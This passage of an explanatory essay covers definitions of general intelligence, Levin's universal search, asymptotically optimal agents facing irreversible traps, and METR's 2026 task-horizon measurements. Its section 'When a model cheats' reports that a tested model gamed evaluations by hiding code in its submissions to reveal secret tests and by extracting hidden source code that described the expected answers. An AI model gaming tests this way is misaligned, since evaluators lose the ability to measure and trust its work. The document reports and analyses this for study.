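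Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people have some idea how to approach, from mysteries, which remain as obscure as when people first raised them. A rat can learn to run many kinds of maze, but not one where it has to turn right at every prime-numbered junction. Chomsky thinks humans, who are also animals, should have limits of this kind too, and that these limits come from the same source as our abilities. Children learn a language quickly from little evidence because they are born expecting certain kinds of grammar, and the same expectations would make some other kinds very hard for them to learn. The no-free-lunch theorem describes a similar trade-off, but Chomsky thinks biology has fixed which things humans find easy to learn and which they find hard.

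Colin McGinn calls such a limit "cognitive closure". A mind is closed to some property if its ways of forming concepts can't produce an understanding of that property. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he argues that humans are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. We learn about our experiences only through introspection and about neurons only by observing the brain, and neither method shows us both. He also argues that we can't infer the missing property from what we observe, because explaining a physical observation only ever requires more physical concepts. He concludes that consciousness has an entirely natural explanation that humans can't understand.

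The last step in this argument is the weakest. Scientists have often adopted concepts that nobody would have predicted from earlier observations, and McGinn has to rule this out in advance for the brain. The long failure to explain consciousness isn't strong evidence either, since a problem that takes centuries to solve can look unsolvable for most of that time. Daniel Dennett objected that the comparison with animals fails because a monkey can't understand the questions it can't answer, while we understand ours well enough to argue about them. That is some reason for hope, but many people understand a question in mathematics and never manage to follow the answer. Deutsch, who thinks there is only one kind of explainer, would say that nothing is closed to humans in principle.

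Closure to an explanation also needn't stop people from getting results. Someone who copied a brain closely enough might produce a conscious being without knowing why it was conscious. So if capabilities are things an agent can bring about, and explaining isn't one of them, McGinn could be right about consciousness even if humans could learn to produce any result.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

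Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to stop aiming for AGI. They think a definition should describe something that could exist, use its terms consistently, and provide a way to measure progress. They reject Chollet's definition because he calls human intelligence "general" only in a limited sense, which they consider a contradiction in terms. They reject Legg and Hutter's because no finite system could be strong in every computable environment. This last objection is a little unfair, because Legg and Hutter's formula is a scale that gives every agent a score, however low.

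Their replacement is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI. An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks outside the human range. They measure SAI by how quickly it learns. They don't define "useful", saying their argument doesn't depend on the definition.

The definition of SAI keeps most of the acquisition definition. It assesses a system by what it could learn, not by what it can already do, and it still covers *any* task in a very large class. Goldfeder and colleagues exclude only the useless tasks, which had made the class impossibly large, and add the requirements that the system surpass people and learn fast. Any SAI would therefore meet the acquisition definition for everything humans can do. Goldfeder and colleagues deny that humans are general, and no human comes near the target they set.

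Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is closest to Chollet's, but the two measures can rank the same learners differently. Suppose a program becomes a champion at a new board game overnight by playing ten million games against itself, while a person takes ten years and ten thousand games. The program does better on Goldfeder and colleagues' measure because it learns much faster. Chollet would count the program's ten million games against it, and might well score the person higher. Goldfeder and colleagues welcome self-play and see no reason to use humans as the standard.

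Speed alone also doesn't measure how much a system can learn. A fast learner that could never learn Finnish would still do very well on a speed test that left out Finnish. The word "any" in the definition excludes that learner, but the proposed measure doesn't unless someone decides which tasks to include and how to score a task the system never learns.

The paper's slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the one that folds our laundry. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein structures far better than earlier methods because its developers designed and trained it for that task. This is good evidence that trained systems benefit from specialising. It is less clear that the systems doing the learning should be specialised too, and the definition of SAI suggests they shouldn't be. If a system can adapt to any task humans can do, its owners can train one copy on proteins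 and another on laundry.

### More general and less general

A position between LeCun's and Hassabis's is that generality comes in degrees and humans have a lot of it. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, from If Anyone Builds It, grants that human intelligence isn't universal, since people can't learn to play chess as well as the best programs within the game's time limits. It argues that humans are still very general because they have built machines that fly faster than a peregrine falcon and dive deeper than a sperm whale, which is similar to Yudkowsky's example of dams and power stations.

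Machines also differ in how general they are. Deep Blue could play only chess. AlphaGo, which mastered Go, used more general methods, and a variant of its algorithm broke records in chess and played Atari video games. But it still couldn't do everyday tasks such as fetching milk from a shop.

To explain what more general learning might be like, the page describes two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorises the turns from her house to each place she needs to go. Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can drive to places she has never been, avoid traffic, and perhaps even plan the streets of another town. A test of their usual routes would favour Alice, and Beth's advantage would show only with a new destination or a closed road.

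If one learner can acquire everything another can and more, it is plainly more general. But in most pairs, each learner can acquire something the other can't. Bats can navigate by echoes far better than people can without equipment, while people can learn algebra. To say that people are more general, we have to decide how much echolocation is worth compared with algebra and thousands of similar skills. According to the page, there is no mature formal theory of generality. Few people would hesitate to call humans more general than bats, but two very capable AI systems could be much harder to compare.

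Even LeCun talks about generality in degrees. In the AI Podcast interview, he starts to say that humans are "only slightly more general than" something before the interviewer interrupts him. He also tells Manyika that he has no doubt machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, but that he disagrees with the word "general". A commenter quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* suggests that the reasonable version of his view is a complaint about terminology, and that calling the goal "human-level AI" would fix it.

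That is fair as far as his argument with Hassabis goes. Both men think that a brain could compute anything in theory and that it plays chess badly compared with a computer. Fortune (2026) reported that a month later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, both also said that the language models of the time were not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis called AI systems "nowhere near" it. They disagree about whether a mind that is very broad in practice, but unlimited only in theory, should be called general.

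Other questions in this debate are factual. One is whether there are explanations that no human could ever understand, though it is hard to imagine an experiment that would settle it. Another is how much a child's learning depends on the brain's built-in wiring, which biologists can investigate.

Engineers can test whether breadth reduces performance by comparing one system that learns both protein folding and laundry with two specialists that had the same total computing power. LeCun and his co-authors expect the specialists to win unless the broad system develops specialised parts of its own. AlphaGo's successor is compatible with this expectation, because its developers trained a separate network for each game. But the same algorithm produced all of these specialist networks, and the acquisition definition is about the algorithm's range.

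## Two objections to "given enough time"

Hassabis and the acquisition definition both allow a learner "enough time", which is open to two objections. The first is that without a deadline, a program with no insight can count as generally intelligent because it can try everything. The second is that some agents will never acquire a capability, however long they have, because a single mistake can end their chances.

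### Trying every program

For problems whose answers are quick to check, there is a faster method than the exhaustive search from the first section. In *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973), Levin stated that for any such problem, some method takes at most a constant factor longer than the best possible one, plus a modest amount of extra time. He gave no hint of how it worked, according to *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011).

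Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, explains the idea with two algorithms. If you don't know which is faster on your problem, you can alternate between them, one step each, and stop when either finds the answer. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin's universal search does the same with all programs. It can't give infinitely many programs equal shares of the time, so a program of $\ell$ bits gets a fraction $2^{-\ell}$.

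One way to do this, which *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) sets out, is to work in phases. In phase $i$, the search runs every program of up to $i$ bits for $2^{i-\ell}$ steps:

| Phase | Each 1-bit program | Each 2-bit program | Each 3-bit program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 step | | |
| 2 | 2 steps | 1 step | |
| 3 | 4 steps | 2 steps | 1 step |
| 4 | 8 steps | 4 steps | 2 steps |

It checks the output after each run and stops if the answer is correct. No program's code is the beginning of another's, which keeps phase $i$ to at most $2^i$ steps in total.

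Suppose the best program for some problem has $\ell$ bits and needs $\tau$ steps, where $\tau$ is a power of 2. It gets enough time in the phase where $2^{i-\ell} = \tau$. All the phases up to that one add up to less than

$$2^{i+1} = 2^{\ell+1}\,\tau$$

steps, so the search is slower than the best program by a factor of at most $2^{\ell+1}$. This factor is the same for large and small versions of the problem, but it doubles with every extra bit in the program. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) blames it for the method's limited use in practice.

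For example, suppose the best program for putting names in alphabetical order is 60 bits long and needs a million steps for 1,000 names. On a machine that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second, about as many as the fastest supercomputers, Levin's version of universal search would sort the list in 27 days. That is impressive for a method with no built-in information about sorting, since the list has about $10^{2{,}567}$ possible orders. The version in the first section, which treats long and short programs alike, could take tens of billions of years. But if the best sorting program is 100 bits long instead of 60, even Levin's version would take 80 billion years.

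We can also ignore running time and count programs. Suppose a machine could run and check $10^{18}$ programs every second, no matter how long each would normally take.

| Length | Number of programs | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 50 bits | about $10^{15}$ | a thousandth of a second |
| 100 bits | about $10^{30}$ | 40,000 years |
| 200 bits | about $10^{60}$ | $5 \times 10^{34}$ years |
| 1,000 bits | about $10^{301}$ | $3 \times 10^{275}$ years |

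A hundred bits is about 12 letters of ordinary text, and most useful programs are much longer. Faster machines don't help much, because a machine a thousand times faster could try programs only ten bits longer in the same time.

Good teaching helps far more. If a 200-bit program consists of four 50-bit parts, and a teacher can test each part separately, the search finds each part in about a thousandth of a second. Joining the parts takes little longer if the search can refer to each one by a short name. Jürgen Schmidhuber's practical versions of the search use this idea, among others. Hutter describes them as training on problems of increasing complexity and reusing parts of earlier solutions.

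Universal search also needs a fast way to test answers. It can check immediately whether two numbers multiply to 8,051, but checking whether a medicine is safe over thirty years would take thirty years for each candidate. Hutter's more general algorithm doesn't need to check answers and has no huge multiplying factor, but it adds an even larger fixed amount of running time.

### A very patient general intelligence

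Hernández-Orallo (2017) recalls in *General Intelligence* that Ramon Llull, writing in 1305, wanted a single art that could solve every solvable problem. Hernández-Orallo calls a task solvable if some policy with finite resources does well enough at it, and asks whether one policy could do well enough at all solvable tasks. Levin's search is such a policy for tasks that consist of finding an answer that is quick to check. If it also keeps the programs that worked, it meets the acquisition definition for all these tasks.

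Someone could accept that conclusion and say that intelligence has nothing to do with speed. But the definition was attractive partly because it ranked the fifteen-year-old above the tax program because of what she could learn. By the same reasoning, a search program that might fit on one page ranks above her, unless she could also solve every problem in the class.

### Pencil, paper and a tornado

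Deutsch makes a similar argument about people, which depends on the fact that a person can follow any program, given enough paper. Someone who carries out one step a second, eight hours a day, for fifty years completes about 500 million steps, which a laptop can do in about a second. If following a program by hand counted as having the capability, Bostrom's quality superintelligence would just be a speed superintelligence, since a person with enough time could follow its program too.

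Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, asks why pencil and paper should be legitimate if a computer isn't. The line between legitimate and illegitimate aids is hard to draw even for mental arithmetic. He mentions Andrew Drucker's work on using a collection of stock photographs to increase the memory available for mental calculations.

Aaronson mainly objects to leaving the question of speed to engineers once we know something is computable. He thinks speed matters to philosophy when the gap is between polynomial and exponential time. If $n$ is the size of a problem, a method that takes $n^2$ steps is polynomial and one that takes $2^n$ is exponential. At $n = 1{,}000$, the first needs a million steps and the second more than $10^{300}$. He compares this gap to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every *possible* 400-page book.

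One of his examples is the creationist claim that evolution is no more plausible than a tornado assembling a 747 in a junkyard. A tornado could in principle assemble one, but the expected number of tornadoes needed grows exponentially with the number of parts. In simulations, evolution often finds good solutions in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of variables. If we ask only what would happen eventually, we can't tell the two apart. Kurt Gödel, who doubted evolution, asked whether it could produce a human body within *geological* time.

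Aaronson considers the polynomial–exponential gap more useful than the gap between $n$ and $2n$ steps or the gap between finitely and infinitely many steps. The gap between $n$ and $2n$ may depend on trivial details of the machine. The finite–infinite gap doesn't, but he says it is "serenely insensitive to distinctions that we actually care about", such as the one between finding a solution and checking it. The acquisition definition relies on the finite–infinite gap, since it requires only that $t_c$ be finite.

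The rule that polynomial means practical has exceptions. A method that takes $1.00000001^n$ steps is exponential, but for most problems it would be much faster than one that takes $n^{10{,}000}$. Nobody has proved that finding a solution is ever exponentially harder than checking it, although almost all complexity theorists assume so. If they are wrong, Levin's search already finds any answer that is quick to check in polynomial time, though its constant factor could still make it useless.

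Aaronson also gives an example of what a person can do that blind search can't. A person can see, without testing any arrangements, that 1,001 pigeons won't fit into 1,000 holes with one pigeon per hole. The standard programs of 2011, given the same problem as a logical formula, would keep trying one arrangement after another. Researchers have proved that large classes of algorithms need exponential time to solve this problem.

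### Deadlines, growth rates and efficiency

The simplest fix is to set a deadline, $T$. With forty years and the same imaginary machine, exhaustive search can try programs of up to about 90 bits, so it can acquire almost none of the capabilities people care about. But any number of years is arbitrary, and a 40-year limit excludes a learner that needs 41. A deadline in years also makes Hall's fast AI more intelligent than the same program running at human speed. Counting steps instead of years avoids this dependence on speed.

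One could instead limit how fast the time needed may grow as tasks get harder. A lock might have $n$ switches and one secret setting. If it gives no sign until every switch is right, nobody can do better than trying settings one by one, which takes about half of the $2^n$ possibilities on average. If each switch clicks when it reaches the right position, one test per switch is enough, so a person who notices the clicks can open a 100-switch lock in a few minutes.

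Universal search can also open the clicking lock, which makes this repair tricky to state. The program "move each switch until it clicks" is short and works for a lock of any size. The search takes an enormous but fixed amount of time to find this program, and after that its time grows no faster than the person's as locks get bigger. A limit on how fast time grows with the size of the lock therefore doesn't exclude universal search. The limit has to be on how fast time grows with the length of the method the agent must learn, because the search's time doubles with each extra bit of that length.

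Even then, no learner could meet a polynomial limit for every task, since the silent lock takes every learner exponential time to open. So the class $C$ would have to leave out tasks that give no feedback along the way. A growth rate can also be defined only for a family of tasks of increasing difficulty, and it isn't obvious which family speaking Finnish belongs to.

The remaining repair is to measure efficiency. Chollet's formula does this but doesn't count computation, so a learner can search through trillions of programs between two observations without lowering its score. To exclude exhaustive search, a measure also has to account for computation, as some of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's tests do by including physical time.

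For most practical purposes, a deadline seems the best of these, if there is a reason for its length. An employer might give a new system three years, for example, because it gives apprentices that long. The growth limit comes closer to explaining why exhaustive search is unintelligent, but it would be much harder to apply.

### Two doors

None of these repairs helps an agent that has plenty of time but can't use it. Suppose an agent faces two identical doors. One leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 every day forever, and the other to a room that never gives any reward. Whichever door it goes through locks behind it.

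| What the agent does | Reward per day if the left room pays | Reward per day if the right room pays |
|---|---|---|
| goes left | 1 | 0 |
| goes right | 0 | 1 |
| tosses a coin | 1/2 on average | 1/2 on average |
| stays outside | 0 | 0 |

If the agent goes left with probability $p$, it averages $p$ in one version and $1-p$ in the other, and the smaller of these can't exceed 1/2. An agent that chooses by coin toss expects to be 500 short after a thousand days, and 500,000 short after a million, compared with one that knew the right door. Computer scientists call this shortfall regret. Learning normally means regret grows more slowly than time, so the average shortfall per day approaches zero.

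Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives almost the same example, with two actions instead of doors, and points out that every algorithm must fail in at least one version. With the box of four buttons in the previous section, a learner could press the remaining buttons and see what happened, but here the only experiment that identifies the bad door ruins the agent.

For each version, some agent succeeds. For example, an agent that always goes left does perfectly when the reward is in the left room. But no single agent succeeds reliably in both versions, so if $C$ includes finding the reward in either version with no other information, no agent is generally intelligent relative to $C$.

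### Doing as well as possible from here

One response is to ask for less. An agent is asymptotically optimal if it eventually does as well as anything could *from its current position*, whatever it did to get there. Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter defined two versions of this in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). In the strong version,

$$V^*_\mu(h_t) - V^\pi_\mu(h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

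with probability 1 in every environment $\mu$ being considered. Here $h_t$ is everything that has happened up to time $t$, $V^\pi_\mu$ is the discounted reward that agent $\pi$ can expect from then on, and $V^*_\mu$ is the most that any agent could expect. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1.

The weak version requires only that the *average* of these gaps over time approach zero. Suppose a machine has one lever that pays out two times in three and another that pays out one time in three. An agent that pulls the worse lever on days 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and otherwise pulls the better one, is weakly optimal. It pulls the worse lever only 11 times in the first 1,024 days. But it isn't strongly optimal, because it never stops pulling that lever entirely.

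Asymptotic optimality is probably the closest formal equivalent of "given enough time". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that any finite period is irrelevant to it, so an agent can waste its first million years and still be asymptotically optimal. *AIXIjs* (2017) points out that once an agent is in a trap, every policy counts as optimal, because no other policy would do better from there. The agent in the room that never gives a reward is therefore asymptotically optimal.

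Such agents exist in theory. One method, Thompson sampling, picks a hypothesis about the environment at random, favoring likelier ones, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that its expected gap approaches zero. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) introduced another agent, Inq, in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. Inq explores more when it expects to learn more, and it meets the strong version in all computable environments if its horizon is bounded. However, Lattimore and Hutter had shown that no asymptotically optimal agent can be computable, so real programs could only approximate these agents.

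### What exploring everything leads to

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020), by the three researchers behind Inq, proves that an agent that tries everything will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or "incapacitated". One of the three recalls in the paper that, as a child, he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful.

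They assume that the environment never restarts and that the agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, so it can't rule any of them out in advance. They also assume "no heaven", meaning that nothing the agent can do in its actual environment brings nearly maximal reward forever. The result holds even without this last assumption for the asymptotically optimal agents that researchers had already described.

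The first step of the proof is to show that the agent must try everything. Suppose it tries some plan, such as jumping off a cliff, five times and then never again. Some computable environment looks identical up to that point, but the sixth jump leads to perfect rewards forever. An agent that never jumps again is far from optimal in that environment. The same argument applies after any number of jumps, so an agent that becomes optimal in every computable environment must keep jumping from time to time.

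Now suppose each jump has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent. Its chance of surviving $m$ jumps is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^m,$$

which approaches zero. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving a thousand jumps and less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving ten thousand.

The agent can escape destruction only if destruction becomes unavailable, meaning that there is no longer a recognisable kind of situation that keeps coming up and in which a fixed plan would destroy the agent with at least some minimum probability. Cohen and his co-authors call this incapacitation because an advanced agent that *couldn't* destroy itself, even deliberately, would have lost much of its power to act. They note that mental hospitals worry even about pens. For the weak version of optimality, the dangerous situation may keep coming up, but in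 a share of moments that doesn't stay above any fixed level.

"Incapacitated" may be too strong for some cases. A chess program can't destroy itself by playing chess, and nobody considers it disabled. But an agent that can use tools, travel and handle electricity would have to give up most of these abilities to become unable to harm itself.

An agent that stops exploring avoids this outcome, but it can miss rewards that only become available later. In an example from the same paper, a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. A risky action might give a reward of 1 from the start, only after some unknown round, or never. The agent initially assigns "never" a probability of 1/2. Trying the risky action in the first round is worth about 0.59 on average, compared with 0.5 for always playing safe. If the risky action has still given no reward by round 100, the probability of "never" is 102/103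 and another attempt is worth at most 0.46, so a sensible agent gives up. If the rewards were going to start in round 5,000, this agent will never find out. AIXI can stop exploring for the same reason.

So an agent that insists on finding every opportunity will eventually meet disaster if its world stays dangerous, while an agent that doesn't may miss some opportunities forever. This affects the acquisition definition only when $C$ is very large. A person can learn bookkeeping, for example, without first testing everything else she might be able to do.

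### Undoing mistakes, asking for help and accepting risk

Researchers usually avoid these results by assuming that agents can recover from their mistakes. Leike and his co-authors prove that with such an assumption, and some minor ones about discounting, Thompson sampling's regret grows more slowly than time. Other researchers let the agent start again after each attempt, as a pilot does in a simulator. Kosoy objects that neither approach is acceptable for a spacecraft or surgery when no simulation is accurate enough. Cohen and his co-authors suggest that parents do something similar for children by keeping their surroundings nearly safe to explore, so that a child may break an arm but not her neck.

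A mentor can help when mistakes are permanent. An agent facing the two doors needs to ask only once. Under Kosoy's algorithm, the agent lets an adviser decide whenever it isn't confident that its own choice is safe. She assumes a finite number of possible environments, and an adviser who never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, her upper bound on the average shortfall falls by a factor of ten, while requests for help grow only about tenfold.

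Cohen and his co-authors designed an agent called Mentee that works in any computable environment. It asks its mentor for help less and less often, and eventually does at least as well as the mentor would. They tested it on a ten-by-ten grid where about a fifth of the squares held traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than the mentor and three agents that explored for themselves, and it deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. But it is guaranteed only to do as well as its mentor, so it might never acquire a capability that the mentor lacks.

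In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend this kind of result to environments with infinitely many states by letting the agent apply what it learned in one state to similar ones. The agent's regret and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than time. They think this may be the first proof that an agent can become self-sufficient in an unknown, high-stakes environment without restarts.

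These are good reasons to allow teachers in the acquisition definition, but someone must have taught the mentor. People know which mushrooms are poisonous because other people ate them. If two explorers reach the doors and one watches from outside while the other goes through, the survivor learns which room has the reward. A community can therefore learn things that a lone explorer would die trying to learn, provided its members don't all take the same risk at once. This supports Hall's idea that the scientific community is a better candidate for universality than any one scientist.

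Another reply is to require success only with high probability. This doesn't help an agent that knows nothing about the doors, since its chance of success is still 1/2. But if 99% of the left doors in that building lead to a room with a reward, going left is 99% reliable. The agent then has information about its world and no longer has to prepare for every computable environment.

Over a long life, a low average risk per decision can still add up to a high total risk of catastrophe. An agent whose risk averages one in a thousand per decision would expect ten catastrophes in ten thousand decisions, if it could survive the first. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) contrasts results that make the average risk approach zero with its own result, which makes the total risk approach zero but relies on asking for help.

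### Lifespans, memories and rivals

Even without traps, an agent has to survive until it has finished learning. Suppose a machine doesn't age but has a 1% chance of a fatal accident each year. It has a 61% chance of lasting the 50 years that one skill might take, and less than a 1% chance of lasting 500. To have a real chance of unlimited time, its annual risk must keep falling. If that risk starts at 0.1% and halves every century, the risks over all future years add up to about 0.2, which gives the machine an 82% chance of never having a fatal accident.

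Memory limits an agent differently. An agent can forget Finnish while learning surgery and still satisfy the acquisition definition, but no amount of practice will give it a single capability that needs more storage than it has. Notebooks and disks extend the limit, but only for capabilities the agent can exercise while looking things up.

Even an agent that never dies or forgets can run out of time if it has rivals. Once somebody has proved a theorem, nobody else can be the first to prove it. In other cases, the standard keeps rising. If a chess player is 100 rating points behind the champion and gains 12 points a year while the champion gains 10, she catches up in 50 years. If she gains only 8, she falls further behind each year even though she is improving.

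## What AI systems in 2026 can do and what they can learn

Suppose an accountancy firm uses a language model to sort invoices, and one client has an unusual rule that deposits count as income in the month of delivery. A clerk explains the rule on Monday, and the model follows it for the rest of the conversation. On Tuesday, in a new conversation, it gets the deposits wrong again.

The firm could have the model read a file of notes every morning, or ask the developer to train the rule into the weights. Both methods get the deposits right, but the first counts as learning by the model and its notes, while the second counts as the developer making a new model.

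The model alone can learn only from its current input, so it can learn no more over a year of conversations than in a single conversation. It meets the acquisition definition only for capabilities that are already in its weights or that it can learn within a single input.

With notes and tools, the system can keep adding to what it has learned. If it can run programs and add storage, it fairly easily meets the definition for any task whose solutions can be checked quickly, because it could run Levin's search. It is more useful to ask what the system can learn by a deadline.

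A developer can change almost anything about its models by retraining them, but it also employs people. If people can acquire every capability in the class, the company could do so before it built any AI. We can therefore learn little about AI from whether the company is generally intelligent until we know how much of the learning the AI did.

### How long a task a model can do

The best-known measure of what these systems can do now comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve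 crosses 50%. One way to write such a curve is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^k},$$

where $t$ is the human time, $H$ is the 50% horizon, and $k$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

In May 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of "at least 16 hours", meaning it would succeed half the time on tasks that long. The technology writer Ramez Naam gives its 80% horizon as about 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If we take both figures as exact and assume the odds of success follow a power law in task length, the odds halve each time the task length doubles.

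| Time a person needs | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 67% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 33% |

The top row is only inferred from the curve. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that a 50% standard doesn't measure reliability. The complaint is fair if having a capability means being able to bring about a result reliably. But a 50% horizon doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of success on every task. METR looked at tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours for GPT-5, whose horizon it estimated at the time to be 2 hours 17 minutes. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, so it had the capability to do those even by the stricter definition.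 It failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent works. METR says agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR could give only a lower bound because it was running out of hard tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in its suite take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Its estimates of shorter horizons were already very uncertain. For example, its 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

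### When a model cheats

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three horizons that can't all be right. Metavert lists them:

| What METR did with runs where the model cheated | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| counted them as failures | about 11.3 hours |
| left them out | about 71 hours |
| counted them as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR didn't consider any of these measurements robust. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. METR (2026) reports that it caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

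The choice between 11 and 270 hours depends partly on which capability METR wants to measure. Someone who wants working software should count these runs as failures, because finding the answer key doesn't produce any. But a model that can reliably get around a test has a capability that a security engineer would want to know about. The middle figure is the hardest to interpret, since the tasks on which Sol cheated may have been the ones it couldn't otherwise do.

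### Longer tasks and messier ones

METR has since added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones to its suite (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 20 November 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, growth remains exponential on tasks with answers a computer can check. Models did worse when the work called for judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

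Models have improved even at designing tests. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar is presumably lower than the level at which a model would be useful to METR.

The horizon's growth rate is also less clear than it looks on the chart. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. It finds that difficulty hardly changes among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily for longer ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

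Results from inside AI companies are lower than the benchmark suggests. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take 4 to 8 hours, up from 13%, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The article also reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents as the models improved.

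Naam estimates that the 80% horizon for real work, meaning the length of task that AI completes successfully 80% of the time, is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. He calculates that estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI.

Part of this gap may come from how METR times people. Its tasks are self-contained and require no knowledge of a project's history, and METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer. Naam reports that an expert who knows the area might be up to ten times faster. At ten times the speed, a two-hour METR task would take such an expert 12 minutes, and the gap at OpenAI would shrink from a factor of 33 to a little over 3.

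### A new hire every morning

A new hire gradually gains an insider's knowledge of the workplace. In METR's test, the agent's six attempts at a task are independent, so the sixth doesn't benefit from the first five. A person who had debugged the same program five times would debug it much faster the sixth time.

The rise in horizons over the years doesn't show that any system learned anything after its training. Lee gives a horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Different companies trained these models, and a copy of GPT-4 with the same weights and tools would presumably still have a horizon of about 4 minutes.

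A long task requires some learning during the task. METR's typical example is debugging a complex system where each repair exposes new problems, which make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. An agent that can do this for the equivalent of two working days must keep track of what it finds. The time horizon doesn't measure whether the agent remembers any of it in the next task.

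Marcus thinks much of the recent progress comes from tools such as code interpreters and harnesses rather than from the models themselves. One way to test part of this is to make a model answer at once, without writing out its reasoning, or "chain of thought" (CoT). *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a rough 50% horizon of 15 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under these conditions. The paper also cites an earlier forecast, based on data up to April 2026, that such horizons might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

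So the weights alone have improved a great deal, and faster than at least one group of forecasters expected. But 15 to 40 minutes is still well below the hours that leading agents manage when they have room to reason and can run code. This comparison is rough because the tasks are different.

### Learning by changing the weights

The obvious way to keep a trained network learning is to continue training it, but training on a new task can damage its performance on old ones, a problem known as forgetting. *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, published in *Nature* in 2024 by Shibhansh Dohare and co-authors, describes another danger, which is that a network trained for long enough can lose the ability to learn.

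In one experiment, a network had to learn to tell two kinds of pictures apart, then two other kinds, and so on through thousands of pairs. The network got worse at learning new pairs over time, although the tasks didn't get harder and nothing in its environment had trapped it. It classified about 89% of pictures correctly on an early task and about 77% on the 2,000th, which is roughly what a simple linear model could do.

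Dohare and his co-authors found a partial remedy called continual backpropagation. It keeps resetting a small number of a network's least useful units to random values, so that some fresh ones are always available. This preserved the networks' ability to learn in their experiments, though the networks were tiny compared with a modern language model.

Developers can also avoid the problem by training a new model from scratch, but the accountancy firm can't do a full training run every time a client has an odd rule.

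Much of the later work on language agents stores what the agent learns outside its weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) distinguishes agents that improve by updating their weights from agents that improve by changing their harness. An agent of the second kind might notice that it called a tool incorrectly, write down a better procedure, and follow it next time. Its weights never change, so they can't lose their plasticity. But the agent has to write down the right lesson, find it again when it's relevant, and fit it into an input that already contains the new task.

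### Does experience help?

People can easily mistake a strong model for a good learner. Suppose two systems work through fifty related tasks, and we compare their success on the first ten and the last ten.

| | First ten tasks | Last ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
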